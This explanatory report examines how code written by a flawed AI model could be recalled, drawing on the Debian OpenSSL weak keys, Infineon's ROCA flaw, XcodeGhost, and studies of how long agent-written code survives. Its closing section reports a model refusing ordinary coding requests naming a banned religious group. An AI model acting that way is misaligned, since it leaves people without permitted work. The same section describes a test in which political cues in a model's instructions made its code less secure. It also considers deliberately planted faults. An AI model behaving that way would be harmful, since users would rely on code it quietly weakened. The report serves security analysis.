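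The researchers mostly sent private messages to popular projects, which are more likely to have somebody reading them, so the table does not establish that private messages work better than public ones. The 43 projects that Jallow and colleagues contacted had an average of about 4,090 stars, and a published security policy suggests that a project takes such reports seriously. The notification experiment after Heartbleed is better evidence that a direct warning helps, because its researchers chose at random who received it first. The table does show that many owners of active, well-known projects will repair copied code once somebody points to the exact place. A recall would also have to deal with the much larger number of projects that nobody maintains.

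The owners in these studies were mostly volunteers who had published their code. A company that relies on a program to bill its customers has more reason to act on a warning. But its code is usually private, so outsiders could not scan it or send a patch for the exact line. They could only describe the problem and ask the company to search its own code.

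## What happens when the fault lies in the tool that produced the output?

Copied code keeps its flaw after somebody corrects the original, because nothing connects the two. The same is true of a faulty tool's output. A flawed component, such as the image reader in the dental clinic's booking program, does harm while the program runs it, and installing a patched version ends the harm. A flawed producer, such as a program that makes encryption keys, is a tool whose output people keep and use elsewhere. Repairing it stops new faulty output but leaves the old output in use.

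OpenSSL was a flawed component in the case of Heartbleed, and a patched server immediately stopped leaking its memory. Six years earlier, Debian's version of OpenSSL was mainly a flawed producer, because it made keys that attackers could guess. Suppose the clinic's developer made the server's key on a Debian computer in 2007 and installed the patch in May 2008. The patched software would keep using the old key. The key would be just as weak if the developer had copied it to a server that never ran Debian.

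The developer of a flawed AI model could withdraw it within days, but every program containing code the model wrote would run exactly as before. People faced the same problem with the Debian keys, a fault in Infineon's security chips and an altered copy of Apple's development tool, and they dealt with it at very different speeds.

### Debian's guessable keys

A key is safe only if nobody can guess the random numbers behind it. OpenSSL collects unpredictable data in a pool and draws its random numbers from there. In September 2006, Debian's developers changed OpenSSL to stop a warning from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. *When Private Keys are Public* (Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues, 2009) explains that the change also stopped OpenSSL from adding the unpredictable data to the pool. OpenSSL still added the length of that data, which anyone could work out, and the process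 ID, a number the operating system assigns to each running program.

That left very few possible keys:

32,768 process IDs × 3 types of processor × 3 ways of treating a file of saved random data = 294,912 keys

Each key length had about 300,000 possible keys, fewer than the number of six-digit PINs, so covering eight common lengths required about 2.4 million keys. An attacker could generate them all in hours or days, store them in a table, and look up a server's public key to find the matching private key. Defenders could use the same table to identify weak keys remotely, without the owners' help.

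The table covered only keys made in the usual way. Unusual settings, or a different program calling OpenSSL, could produce equally weak keys that were not in the table. The Debian Wiki lists about twenty programs whose keys might need replacing, including mail servers, private network software and the anonymity service Tor.

Debian announced the flaw on 13 May 2008. Four days later, Yilek and colleagues began connecting about once a day to 59,100 encrypted web servers that people at the University of California, San Diego, had recently used. They found weak keys on 751 of the servers. After almost six months, 30% of the servers that had weak keys at the start still had them. The share was 49% when counted by certificate instead of by server, partly because operators who used one certificate on several servers tended to replace it sooner.

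If flawed certificates had been removed at a constant rate, leaving 30% after 173 days would mean a half-life of about 100 days. Earlier studies of ordinary serious flaws had found half-lives of 10 to 20 days in the first weeks. Replacement after the Debian flaw also continued steadily for months, without the early rush seen in those studies. Some of that replacement had nothing to do with the flaw. Certificates usually expired after a year or two, and 34% of all the servers in the survey changed theirs during the same period.

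In 24 cases, a certificate authority issued a new certificate for the same weak key, even though the major authorities were trying to detect such keys. Another 22 servers that had previously shown secure certificates started using weak ones during the survey. The researchers do not explain why, but restoring an old backup would have that effect.

Some administrators may have had sensible reasons to wait. The danger from eavesdropping on a site's traffic grew a little each day, so they had no clear deadline. Replacing the certificate also did little to stop an impostor, because many browsers would still accept the old one, as they did after Heartbleed.

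### Weak keys sixteen years later

Debian's weak keys have lasted longest among the many kinds that, unlike web certificates, don't expire. *Random number generation done wrong* (Heninger, 2017) cites a 2013 count of 31,111 servers that still used them for SSH, the standard system for logging in to a remote computer. These were 0.34% of the SSH servers with RSA keys, a common type.

Böck (2024), in *16 years of CVE-2008-0166*, examined 355,055 keys that mail servers for popular domains use to sign email, so that recipients can check which domain sent it. Debian's flawed OpenSSL had generated 855 of them. The affected domains included those of Cisco, Oracle and Entrust, which sells certificates. Böck suspects unlucky timing, because the standard for signing email appeared in 2007, while the flaw was active. The standard never required anyone to change a key, so some companies probably set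 one up that year and forgot it.

The 855 records contained only 22 different keys, and 777 of the records had the same one, mostly because they pointed to a server belonging to the email company Cakemail. Böck's message to Cakemail's published security address bounced, but the company later appears to have replaced the key. That one change would have fixed hundreds of domains without their owners doing anything.

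An attacker can sign forged email with an abandoned key for as long as the domain still lists it. An unused key is therefore dangerous until somebody withdraws it, unlike unused code, which can be harmless if nothing calls it. The Czech search company Seznam did not believe its key was a problem, because the company was no longer using it.

In a newer study, *On the Security of SSH Client Signatures*, Bäumer, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) collected the public keys that people use to log in to GitHub, GitLab and Launchpad, three sites that host source code. In January 2025, only about 113 of the 10.4 million RSA keys were Debian's weak ones. Most of the weak keys that appeared in both of their surveys were on Launchpad, which belongs to Canonical, the company behind the Debian-based system Ubuntu.

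These counts cover different kinds of key, so they don't show a single decline over time, but they do show that keys stayed in use even though they were easy to recognise. When Bäumer and colleagues uploaded a weak Debian RSA key as a test, all three sites accepted it, although anyone had been able to check for such keys for more than sixteen years.

### The trace in Infineon's keys

The German company Infineon makes security chips for identity cards, passports and computers. From 2012 at the latest, software on many of its chips generated RSA keys that attackers could break. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, a 2017 paper by Nemec, Sys and colleagues, described the flaw, which became known as ROCA after the paper's title. The researchers never saw the software, but worked out its method by studying large numbers of keys the chips had made. Chips containing the flawed software had passed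 demanding security certifications.

An RSA public key contains a large number *N*, which is the product of two secret prime numbers. Infineon's software built both primes by a shortcut, probably to save time on a slow chip:

prime = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

Here "mod *M*" means the remainder after division by *M*, the fixed product of the smallest primes (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and so on). Only *k* and *a* varied from one key to the next. For a 512-bit key, each prime should have had close to 256 bits of randomness but had only 99. Breaking a 2048-bit key could take up to 100 years on one processor core, but an attacker could divide the work among thousands of cores.

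Anyone can also detect the shortcut by division. Since *M* is a multiple of 11, the first part of the formula leaves no remainder when divided by 11. The second part always leaves 1 or 10, because every power of 65,537 does. A faulty key is the product of two such primes, so it also leaves 1 or 10, whereas an ordinary key can leave any remainder from 1 to 10. Similarly, a faulty key divided by 37 always leaves 1, 10 or 26, out of 36 possible remainders.

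An ordinary key has a 1 in 5 chance of passing the first test and a 1 in 12 chance of passing the second, so about 1 in 60 passes both by luck. The full test uses every prime in *M*, at least 39 of them, so a false match is almost impossible. It takes microseconds, and Nemec and colleagues found no false positives when they ran it on a million keys.

Unlike Debian's table, this test does not require anyone to generate the faulty keys in advance. It identifies the tool that made a key, no matter how the key was made public. Code from an AI model would be much easier to recall if it carried a similar trace. But the trace in these keys survived only because nobody edits a key, since changing a few digits would stop it working. Programmers routinely rename, rearrange and combine code, which could erase a trace.

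### How Estonia renewed its identity cards

Estonians use their identity cards to log in to about 5,000 public and private services and to sign documents. The cards contained Infineon chips, and about 800,000 cards had faulty keys, in a country of 1.3 million people. Anyone who worked out a card's secret key could have logged in and signed documents as its owner.

The main dates come from two notices by Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA), *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) and *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018).

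| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 August 2017 | The researchers warned RIA |
| 25 October 2017 | RIA released a software update for the cards |
| 31 October 2017 | Large-scale renewal began |
| 3 November 2017 | The police and border guard suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards |
| 8 December 2017 | Owners had renewed 327,000 cards |
| 31 March 2018 | Owners had renewed 494,000 cards |
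| 1 April 2018 | The authorities permanently revoked the remaining certificates |

The update left Infineon's key generator unrepaired and switched the cards to elliptic-curve cryptography, which uses a different type of key that the chips could already make. Cybernetica worked on the response, and its *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* reports that choosing this solution was quick because there were few alternatives. Most of the time went on building and testing the new card software, adapting the remote update system, and preparing online services to accept the new keys.

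Anyone with a card reader could then renew a card from home. According to *Nearly 300,000 ID card certificates not renewed by March 31 deadline*, from Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, owners renewed 356,000 cards this way and the other 138,000 at police service points. Technical problems appeared immediately, and the police extended their opening hours and set up temporary desks in shopping centres. According to ERR's *272,000 renew ID card certificates, authorities say busiest time over*, even people who had renewed their cards probably could not use them to encrypt documents until the end of the year.

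RIA says that by the end of March owners had renewed 95% of the cards in electronic use and 65% of all suspended cards. Most of the rest had not been used electronically for a year, though about 30,000 had been. On an ordinary survival curve, these unrenewed cards would have stayed vulnerable for years. Revocation made them useless for logging in or signing, even if their owners never heard of the problem, but they stayed valid as photo ID.

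The whole process took seven months from the first warning, but the dangerous part ended after 65 days, when suspension stopped people from using the faulty certificates. Old signatures mostly remained trustworthy, because Estonia adds an official time stamp to each one, which can prove that somebody signed a document before the flaw became public. RIA knew of no case of anyone misusing a card's key.

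Estonia was better prepared than most others affected by the flaw. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) puts the number of faulty chips worldwide at a billion or more, in identity documents from at least ten other countries and in computers from several large manufacturers. It describes Estonia as the only country that had built a system for remote renewal. Other countries revoked their certificates outright, whereas Estonia could suspend them and let owners reactivate their cards by renewing the certificates. RIA also acknowledges that the outcome would have been much worse if the chips had not contained a second kind of cryptography. The official channels for reporting flaws had failed, and Estonia learned of this one only because the researchers got in touch.

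Bäumer and colleagues still found 93 ROCA keys in June 2023, all on GitLab or Launchpad. GitHub had none, and it was the only one of the three sites that rejected a ROCA key in their tests. By January 2025 the total had fallen to 25, mainly because of a large drop on GitLab, probably after the researchers had reported the first batch. Checking keys at upload takes the site little effort and doesn't depend on millions of users knowing what ROCA is.

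### An altered copy of Apple's development tool

Developers build iPhone apps with Xcode, a program that Apple distributes for free. In 2015, somebody in China offered altered copies through Baidu's file-sharing service and advertised them on developers' forums. Many developers used them because Apple's servers were slow to reach from China. *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps*, by Unit 42 researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that the altered installers contained an extra file of ready-made program code. The altered Xcode added that code to each app it built, so developers could not have found it by reading their own source code.

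The added code sent details such as the app's name and the phone's type to servers the attackers controlled. It could also receive commands, and Unit 42 warned that attackers could use it to trick people into entering their passwords. Apple said it had no information that anyone had used the code maliciously.

Chinese developers raised the alarm on 16 September 2015. Four days later, Fortune (2015) reported that the security company Qihoo 360 had found 344 infected apps, and that Apple would not give its own count. Apple's count became public years later, through emails in its court case with the games company Epic. Vice's *The Fortnite Trial Is Exposing Details About the Biggest iPhone Hack* quotes one in which an Apple manager put the total at more than 2,500 apps, with 203 million downloads by 128 million customers. The apps included WeChat, China's main messaging app. These figures seem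 to cover every download of those apps up to that date, so some of the 128 million customers may never have had an infected version.

Apple quickly removed the infected apps from its store and worked with their developers to restore clean versions. Developers could easily repair their apps by downloading the real Xcode and rebuilding from the same source code. Apple also knew which customers had downloaded which apps, a record that nobody had for Log4j. Even so, Apple's staff expected to need several days to translate a warning email and at least another week to send it to everyone, and they were not sure the mailing system could list the right apps for each customer. Apple later told Vice that it had kept users informed, but did not specifically say that it had notified them all.

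Removing an app from the store did not delete it from phones. On 25 September, nine days after the alarm, Verisign counted almost 2.2 million look-ups of the main internet address that the infected apps tried to contact. Many people clearly still had the apps, though one phone could cause many look-ups. In November, *XcodeGhost S* (Kang, Chen and Wei, 2015) reported that the security company FireEye was still seeing infected apps on its customers' networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *iPhone-targeting XcodeGhost Malware Infiltrates US Enterprises* gives the number of affected organisations as 210, with more than 28,000 attempts to reach the attackers' servers.

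According to SC Media's *XcodeGhost hits U.S. firms, targets iOS 9*, 70% of the victims among FireEye's customers were running an older version of the iPhone's operating system. People who put off system updates may put off app updates too, which would explain why they still had the infected apps. No later count shows how long the last infected copies stayed on phones.

Shutting down the attackers' servers did not make those copies safe either. The apps exchanged messages with the servers over an unprotected connection, and the encryption key was easy to find in the code. Unit 42 pointed out that anyone who could intercept a phone's traffic, for instance on a café's Wi-Fi, could still send commands to an infected app.

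FireEye also found XcodeGhost S, a changed version of the added code that worked on Apple's newer system and had escaped detection. Searching for the original code was fast and accurate, but it worked only if the attackers left that code unchanged.

### Why some replacements were quicker

| | Debian's OpenSSL | Infineon's chips in Estonia | XcodeGhost |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was faulty | The random numbers behind each key | The method of building primes | Code that the tool added to apps |
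| How to recognise the output | Look the key up in a table | Divide the public key by small primes | Search for the added code, or watch for the addresses it contacts |
| Who had a list of the output | Nobody | The Estonian state | Apple |
| How long replacement took | 30% of weak web servers left after six months; some email keys left after 16 years | 65% of suspended cards renewed in five months; the rest disabled | Quick in Apple's store; still incomplete on phones after seven weeks |

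Recognising the flawed output was necessary for removing it, but cannot explain the differences in how long it lasted, since it was easy to recognise in all three cases. Debian's keys lasted longest, even though anyone could look up the usual ones in a table.

A central list helped much more when its holder could also act on it. Apple and Estonia both knew where the faulty output had gone. Apple could use its list to remove the affected apps from its store and warn their owners, but each owner then had to update or delete the app. Estonia could turn off every affected certificate in one day.

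Switching the certificates off also gave people a reason to renew. An Estonian who tried to log in to a bank in November 2017 found that the card no longer worked and that renewing it would fix this. The owner of a weak Debian key gets no such prompt, because the key still encrypts traffic normally. Remote renewal then made the repair easy enough for most cardholders to do at home. Without it, all 494,000 renewals would have gone through the police service points, which were already busy with 138,000 of them.

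Estonia could do this because people had alternatives. Many could use Mobile-ID, which works through a phone and gained 26,000 users during the crisis. Suspending the cards on 31 August, the day after the warning, would have protected better against attackers, but no update existed yet, and people would have lost access to essential services for weeks.

Expiry dates also help, and they work without an emergency response. Debian's weak web certificates were due to expire within a few years, and the major certificate authorities tried not to renew them. The email keys had no expiry date, and hundreds were still in place sixteen years after Debian fixed the flaw.

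The three cases compared here differ in many other ways. Estonia is a small country whose citizens were used to digital services, and an identity card matters more to its owner than a game does. The evidence also can't separate the effects of remote renewal and suspension, because Estonia introduced both within ten days.

### What code from a flawed model would lack

A model's code would be harder to recognize than the output in any of these cases. In normal use, Debian's flawed OpenSSL could make only 294,912 keys of each length, so researchers could list them in advance. A model's possible output has no such limit. Code checkers could still find a careless pattern that a model repeats, but the changed version of XcodeGhost shows that a small variation can defeat a search.

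No authority has a list of the code a model has written. The company that runs the model knows its customers and may have kept some of their conversations, so its position is a little like Apple's. But it doesn't know which suggestions a developer kept, or where the finished program went. If people run a freely available model on their own computers, the company that released it may not know who they are.

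Whether a program can be updated remotely depends on the program itself, not on who wrote its code. The clinic's developer can replace the booking program on its server in minutes, while a model's code in a till or a security camera could be as hard to reach as the flawed OpenSSL was. Deciding what the update should contain is a bigger obstacle. Any new random key can replace an old one, and an app developer with the genuine Xcode could rebuild the app from the same source code. But when a model is flawed, the source code itself is the faulty output, so somebody has to work out what each piece was supposed to do and write a correct replacement.

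The model's developer can switch off the model. Like Debian's correction of its package, this prevents new faults but does not fix old ones. Nobody can switch off the code the model has already written in the same way. App stores could remove programs known to contain it, and cloud companies could in theory stop running them, but disabling a hospital's prescription system could do more damage than the flaw. Code also has no expiry date, so owners have no fixed day by which they must replace it.

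A company that used one model for its own software would be in the best position to recall the code. It could search its own projects, install replacements on its own servers and order its teams to turn off anything they had not checked. If it had recorded which code came from the model, its recall could resemble Estonia's, except that each replacement would need separate work. Debian's keys are the closer precedent for code that has spread through public projects and other people's products, but even then researchers could list the keys that people had made in the usual way.

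## How long does AI-written code stay in place?

A weak Debian key could stay in use for sixteen years because nobody had a reason to touch it. Source code changes much more often, because developers rewrite, move and delete it to add features or tidy up. Some of a flawed model's code would disappear this way before anybody organised a code recall. A study of 215 public projects followed every line of agent-attributed code (code that project records credit to an AI coding agent) for at least five months. By the end, developers had changed only about a fifth of it.

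### Ordinary turnover

Suppose a model wrote the dental clinic's appointment calendar and left a flaw in it. A year later, the developer switches to a ready-made calendar and deletes the old file, removing the flaw without ever knowing about it.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, measured how long code stays unchanged, using 644,177 lines that people and AI agents added to public GitHub projects through accepted pull requests between December 2024 and July 2025. They followed each line until the end of 2025, even if somebody moved it or renamed its file. After 30 days, 90.4% of the human-written lines were unchanged. By the end of 2025, developers had changed or deleted 25.0% of them.

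The researchers estimated that only about one in four of the commits that changed these lines corrected a defect, using AI models to classify each commit's purpose. Deleting a whole file accounted for 28% of the changes to human-written lines. Developers therefore remove many flaws by accident, along with the sound code around them.

A changed line can also keep its flaw. In the project lingo.dev, one commit altered 128 lines that the agent Devin had written, but 111 of the changes affected only names, values or layout. If one of those lines had left out a security check, such a change would not have added the check. It would still have hidden where the line came from, because Git's usual tool for tracing a line shows the commit that last changed it. But a tiny edit can fully repair a flaw if it turns a disabled check back on.

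How fast code changes depends heavily on the project. *Code Lifespan Survival Analysis (CLSA)* (2026) uses a statistical model that gives each project its own multiplier for how fast its lines change. The average multiplier is 1 and the estimated variance is 1.45, so a project one standard deviation above the average changes its lines about 2.2 times as fast. Adding the multipliers improved the model's predictions of which of two lines would last longer from 58.7% correct, not much better than chance, to 67.6%.

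Some flaws survive years of changes to the code around them. Heartbleed was in OpenSSL for two years before anybody reported it, and the lookup feature behind Log4Shell was in Log4j for more than eight. Both packages had many users and active developers. Famous flaws are a poor guide to the average, but these two show how long a flaw can stay hidden in code that people are still working on. The agent-attributed lines that Rahman and colleagues followed were at most a year old, so it is too early to tell whether they contain flaws that will stay hidden for years.

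### Does AI-written code last longer than human code?

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman and Shihab (2026) used 648,959 lines from the same 215 projects to test many developers' expectation that AI-written code would be quickly written, quickly accepted and soon thrown away. They compared each agent's lines only with human lines in the same project, so that a fast-changing project would not make its agents' code seem unusually short-lived.

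The main result was a hazard ratio of 0.83. The hazard is the rate at which developers change lines that nobody has changed yet, and the ratio is the hazard for agent-written lines divided by the hazard for human-written lines. If developers changed 100 out of 50,000 such human-written lines in a week, they would change about 83 out of 50,000 such agent-written lines. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.75 to 0.93, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

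The ratio does not mean that agent code lasted 17% longer. By the end of 2025, developers had changed 28.0% of the agent lines and 34.5% of the human ones. The human share is higher than the 25.0% above because Rahman and Shihab's method counted a line as changed even if somebody had only moved it, and gave every pull request the same weight, however many lines it added. The difference took time to appear. The ratio was 1.01 in the first two weeks and 0.65 after 90 days.

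The result depends heavily on how lines are weighted. When every line counted equally, a few enormous pull requests dominated, and the ratio rose to 0.91, a difference from human code that chance could explain. The advantage came from GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, which usually work for a developer who sets the task and reviews the result. Devin, which takes on whole tasks with less supervision, had a ratio of 0.95, not clearly different from people.

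Code may last because it works, because nobody has found its faults, or because it is in a part of the program that rarely changes, so longer survival is not necessarily a sign of quality. More than a third of the lines from Copilot and similar agents were in test files, which developers change less often, compared with about a quarter of human-written lines. Adjusting for the share of test files and for each file's earlier history accounted for about a quarter of the difference in survival.

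### Eighty-eight versions of the same comparison

Other researchers had reached different answers, so Rahman and colleagues tested how much the answer depended on the method. They repeated the analysis in 88 ways, changing, for example, how they tracked a line of code, what they counted as a change and whether they compared code within projects or across them. Half of the analyses covered Devin, and half covered a group of agents that work under closer human supervision (Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code).

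The table gives figures from the most complete count, which weighted every line equally. A change of structure adds, removes or rearranges parts of the code instead of only altering names, values or layout.

| Who wrote the lines | Unchanged after 30 days | Changed by the end of 2025 | Changed in structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.4% | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| Supervised agents | 88.8% | 20.1% | 15.7% |
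| Devin | 88.2% | 21.5% | 15.3% |

In 24 of the 44 versions, the supervised agents' code lasted longer than human code. In 19 there was no clear difference, and in one the agents' code lasted less long. To test whether this could be chance, the researchers shuffled the labels "human" and "agent" among the pull requests 500 times. Fewer than one shuffle in a hundred gave as many results in favour of the agents. Most of the effect came from Copilot, whose lines were about a third less likely to change at any moment than human lines in the same projects.

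For Devin, 40 of the 44 versions showed no clear difference, three showed its code changing sooner and one showed it lasting longer. A single pull request to a project called pdfme contributed 36,537 lines, or 42% of all Devin's lines in the data, and developers later changed only 4.8% of the lines it added. Excluding that pull request raised Devin's hazard ratio across projects from 0.90 to 1.42.

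Devin's result also depended on how the researchers calculated the margin of error. Deleting a 500-line file is one decision, so counting each line as a separate observation makes the result look far too certain. With that calculation, 15 of the 22 comparisons across projects showed Devin's code changing sooner. When the researchers allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only three did, and more than a third of the random shuffles produced three or more.

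Only 31 projects contained both Devin's code and human code, which was enough to detect a threefold difference in the rate of change but not a much smaller one. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Devin's code lasts as long as human code.

The share of lines counted as changed depends on the method. An earlier version of *Will It Survive?* identified lines partly by their line number, and reported that developers had changed 53.9% of agent lines and 69.3% of human ones, about twice the shares in the revised paper. Rahman and colleagues checked a sample of lines by hand and found that only 35.9% of the changes recorded by the line-number method were real. In many of the other cases, the line had only moved. Predictions based on such figures would be much too optimistic about how soon flawed code disappears.

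### Is AI-written code repaired more often?

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed lines of code in 182 GitHub projects from May 2025 to May 2026. They found that developers changed lines written by AI agents and by humans at similar rates overall, but changed agent lines to correct something at a 46% higher rate. Agents' contributions also introduced more security weaknesses and more packages with known vulnerabilities.

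More correction could mean that agents made more mistakes, or that people looked harder for them. The extra security weaknesses support the first explanation, because automatic scanners found them in the agents' changes at the start. For every additional 10 percentage points of changes a project accepted without review, the maintenance burden of its agent code was about 6% higher. Projects that skip reviews may be careless in other ways too, so this does not prove that reviews would have prevented the extra work.

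Rahman and colleagues could not confirm the higher correction rate. They applied a similar design to their own data and got a ratio of 0.68 when they identified corrections with simple keyword rules, and 1.37 when they used AI models. Chance could explain either result. Keyword rules make obvious mistakes, such as counting the restyling of lingo.dev as a bug fix because its description began with "fix". Xia and Miller's classifier was better, and its labels closely matched a person's on a sample of 100 commits. Their finding is plausible but needs confirmation from other data.

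Popescu and colleagues, whose study Rahman and colleagues summarise, reached a less favourable conclusion about agents. They checked whether every line in a commit was unchanged after three days, one week and three weeks. Human commits stayed intact more often than those of any of the five agents they studied, though the differences were small. The short period may explain part of the disagreement. In Rahman and colleagues' data too, agent lines changed slightly sooner than human ones in the first weeks, but the order reversed after about 45 to 60 days. The choice of projects also matters, because the disadvantage disappeared when Rahman and colleagues compared agents only with people in the same projects.

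When a change is bad enough, developers undo it completely, which is called a revert. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) tracked 26,283 pull requests for 90 days after they were accepted. Developers reverted pull requests from Codex at about half the human rate and those from Devin at about 1.3 times the human rate. The rates for the other three AI agents did not differ clearly from the human rate. Relative to the size of the change, no agent's pull requests needed measurably more follow-up work than human ones.

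Quick repairs are rare for both agents' and human code. Rahman and Shihab cite a study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, which found that 3.68% of agents' pull requests and 2.34% of human ones were followed within 30 days by a pull request that fixed a fault in the same file. The agents did worse, but the other 96% of their pull requests either needed no repair or had faults that nobody had noticed by then.

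### How long the flaws themselves last

A recall would target the faults in a model's code, which may disappear faster or slower than the code as a whole. The largest count comes from Liu and colleagues, who found 484,366 issues in 302,579 commits by AI coding assistants and then looked for each issue in the latest version of its project. They matched the checker's rule and the surrounding code, so an issue still counted if it had moved to another line. Of the issues they tracked, 22.7% were still there, which would be about 110,000 of the total.

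Security issues seem to last longer than other issues. In an earlier version of the paper, which covered nearly the same number of commits, 41.1% of security issues were still present, compared with 30.3% of bugs and 22.7% of cases of untidy code. The last figure matches the revised overall rate by coincidence. The revised paper gives no survival rate for security issues, so 41.1% is only a rough indication. If it applied to all 22,687 security issues in the revised data, about 9,300 would still be in place.

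One possible reason for the difference is that many projects use tools that automatically check for untidy code and point to the exact line. In Stirling-PDF, a program for editing PDF files, Claude left an unused variable, and the maintainer removed it the next day after a warning from such a tool. But when Devin used an undefined variable in Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, it made one function crash, and the maintainer took 42 days to fix it. In December 2024 Devin also wrote a web request with no time limit, which could leave a program waiting forever if the other server never answered. It was still there when Liu and colleagues checked.

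The earlier version also grouped issues by age:

| Time since the AI's commit | Issues still present |
|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 24.8% |
| 3–6 months | 29.3% |
| 6–9 months | 17.9% |
| More than 9 months | 19.2% |

Three quarters of the newest issues were already gone, but about a fifth of the oldest remained. Each row covers different code, so the figures only resemble a survival curve that drops steeply and then flattens. The older commits came from earlier tools and often from different projects, and nobody followed one group of issues through all four periods. The overall 22.7% has the same weakness, since it combines issues from last week with those from more than a year ago.

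It is also surprising that 77% of the issues disappeared when developers had changed only about a fifth of agents' lines in the other data. The results probably differ partly because the counts start at different points. Rahman and colleagues started when a project accepted a change, whereas Liu and colleagues searched every branch of a project, including the side versions in which developers prepare their work. An issue that somebody fixed during review, or that was in an abandoned branch, would therefore count as removed even though it never reached users. Liu and colleagues also counted an issue as gone if developers had deleted or completely rewritten the file, whether or not they knew about the fault.

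These figures include no comparison with human-written code, so the 22.7% is not evidence that faults from AI last longer than faults from people. Liu and colleagues decided against a comparison because developers often use AI without recording it, and the human group would have included some AI-written code. Rahman and colleagues found signs of unrecorded AI use in about 5.5% of a sample of supposedly human pull requests, and could not detect AI use that left no trace.

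Liu and colleagues also limited their sample to commits with an explicit AI label, in three programming languages and in projects with at least 100 stars. Most of the issues were untidy code that an owner could reasonably leave alone. Automatic checkers recognise only familiar mistakes, so the count leaves out the subtle faults that would be hardest to deal with in a recall.

### What waiting would achieve

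The figures for supervised agents give a rough idea of how quickly code turns over. Developers changed 11.2% of the agents' lines in the first 30 days, but only about another 9% of the original lines over the next five or six months. Half the lines would have changed within about six months if the initial rate had continued, but at the slower rate, half of the remaining lines would still be unchanged about three years later.

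This estimate extrapolates from a few months of data to several years, and it assumes that flawed lines change as often as others. A careless mistake that makes a program crash will probably be removed sooner than the estimate suggests, because users complain and somebody fixes it. A fault that a model placed deliberately could last longer, because it would cause no trouble until an attacker used it, and developers would have no reason to look at the code. It could also be in a login or payment function that works well and nobody wants to disturb.

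Attackers would need much less time. In 2025 an average of 44 days passed between the disclosure of a flaw and its first observed use in an attack, according to the estimate that Moody's cited. Faults scattered through different programs might take longer to exploit than one flaw in a popular package, but waiting months or years for the code to be replaced would still be a weak defence against anyone who knew what to look for.

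Turnover can also replace flawed code with more flawed code. In the 2025 data, people made 87.7% of the commits that changed agent-attributed code, but when an agent made the change, it was usually the agent that had written the code. Devin made 85 of the 88 agent commits that changed Devin's code, often within days and as part of the same task. If its model tended to make a dangerous mistake, the new lines could easily contain the same mistake. This matters more as agents do more of the work. At Anthropic, where Claude already writes most of the code, Claude presumably writes most of the replacement code as well.

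Waiting is therefore reasonable mainly for minor faults, and only after the owners have stopped using the flawed model. Waiting can still make a recall smaller, because nobody has to inspect deleted files. An owner who knows that a program will be retired in three months might sensibly protect it until then and spend the inspection time on programs that will stay in use longer.

### Why company code may be different

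All of these studies used public projects on GitHub, but much of the code in a recall would belong to companies. Xia and Miller cite company statements that AI produces 75% of new code at Google and close to 30% of Microsoft's codebase. None of the studies here measured how long that code lasts.

Code in private software could last for a shorter time than code in the public projects studied. Companies pay people to maintain their programs, and a business that changes its products every month will rewrite a lot of code. Private code could equally last longer. A hospital may leave its prescription system alone for years because every change requires expensive testing, and a program for internal accounts may run untouched after its only developer leaves. Few programs like these are among the public projects active enough to enter the studies. Rahman and Shihab, for example, left out archived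 projects, projects with a single contributor and those with the fewest pull requests.

Rahman and Shihab followed code that projects accepted before August 2025, and they caution that their results may not apply to later agents or to private code. Newer agents can write much larger parts of a program at once. Developers might replace such code in large blocks, or avoid touching it because nobody on the team knows how it works.

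GitHub averages would be a poor basis for predicting turnover at any one company. In the public project weave, developers changed 17% of the supervised agents' lines and 93% of the human ones. In another, mini-qr, they changed 73% of the agents' lines and 1% of the human ones, although there were only 30 agent lines. A company that keeps its full code history can measure turnover in each of its programs the same way and find which old code nobody ever changes.

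## What would a recall of one model's code involve?

Ordinary turnover removes code written by a flawed model too slowly to stop an attacker who is already looking for faults in it. An owner who can't wait would have to organise a recall of the code, and few have prepared for one. *How to Respond to a Compromised Open-Weight Model*, a guide from the security software company Zentera, says that businesses rehearse product recalls and package updates but hardly ever the recall of a model. Only one of the seven steps in the guide's own plan deals with what the model has already produced.

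A recall of a model's code might start without a known flaw, a patch or a test that shows whether a system is safe, all of which the people who removed Heartbleed had.

Suppose the dental clinic's developer now runs a company that supplies the booking program to 300 clinics. The main program runs on the company's own servers, and each clinic runs a small reception program on its own computers. An AI model has written 300,000 lines of the company's code over two years, and researchers have just reported that the model often writes insecure programs.

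### Deciding that the model is flawed

A flaw in a package is usually easy to demonstrate, as Heartbleed was. A model's flaw can be harder to demonstrate because it may lie only in how often the model writes insecure code. Every model writes some, so somebody has to show that this one does so unusually often, or in circumstances that make it dangerous.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The US security company CrowdStrike tested whether irrelevant details in the model's standing instructions affected its code (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). Its researchers combined 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of the instructions, one of which told the model that it was writing for a cybersecurity company in Taiwan. They sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests, and had another AI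 model grade the security of every answer.

When the instructions had no added details, 19% of the answers were vulnerable. The share rose to 27.2% when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. Mentioning Uyghurs or the banned religious movement Falun Gong also made the code significantly less secure.

Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the ordinary rate. With 121 versions, chance could produce a few gaps of that size. But the effect was strongest for subjects that are politically sensitive in China, which chance would not explain. DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied.

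CrowdStrike doesn't know the cause. Its researchers think DeepSeek probably didn't train the model to write insecure code. They suggest that training it to follow the Chinese government's political line may have taught it to associate these groups with something bad, and that worse code was a side effect. If so, DeepSeek-R1 was a careless model whose carelessness depended on a cue.

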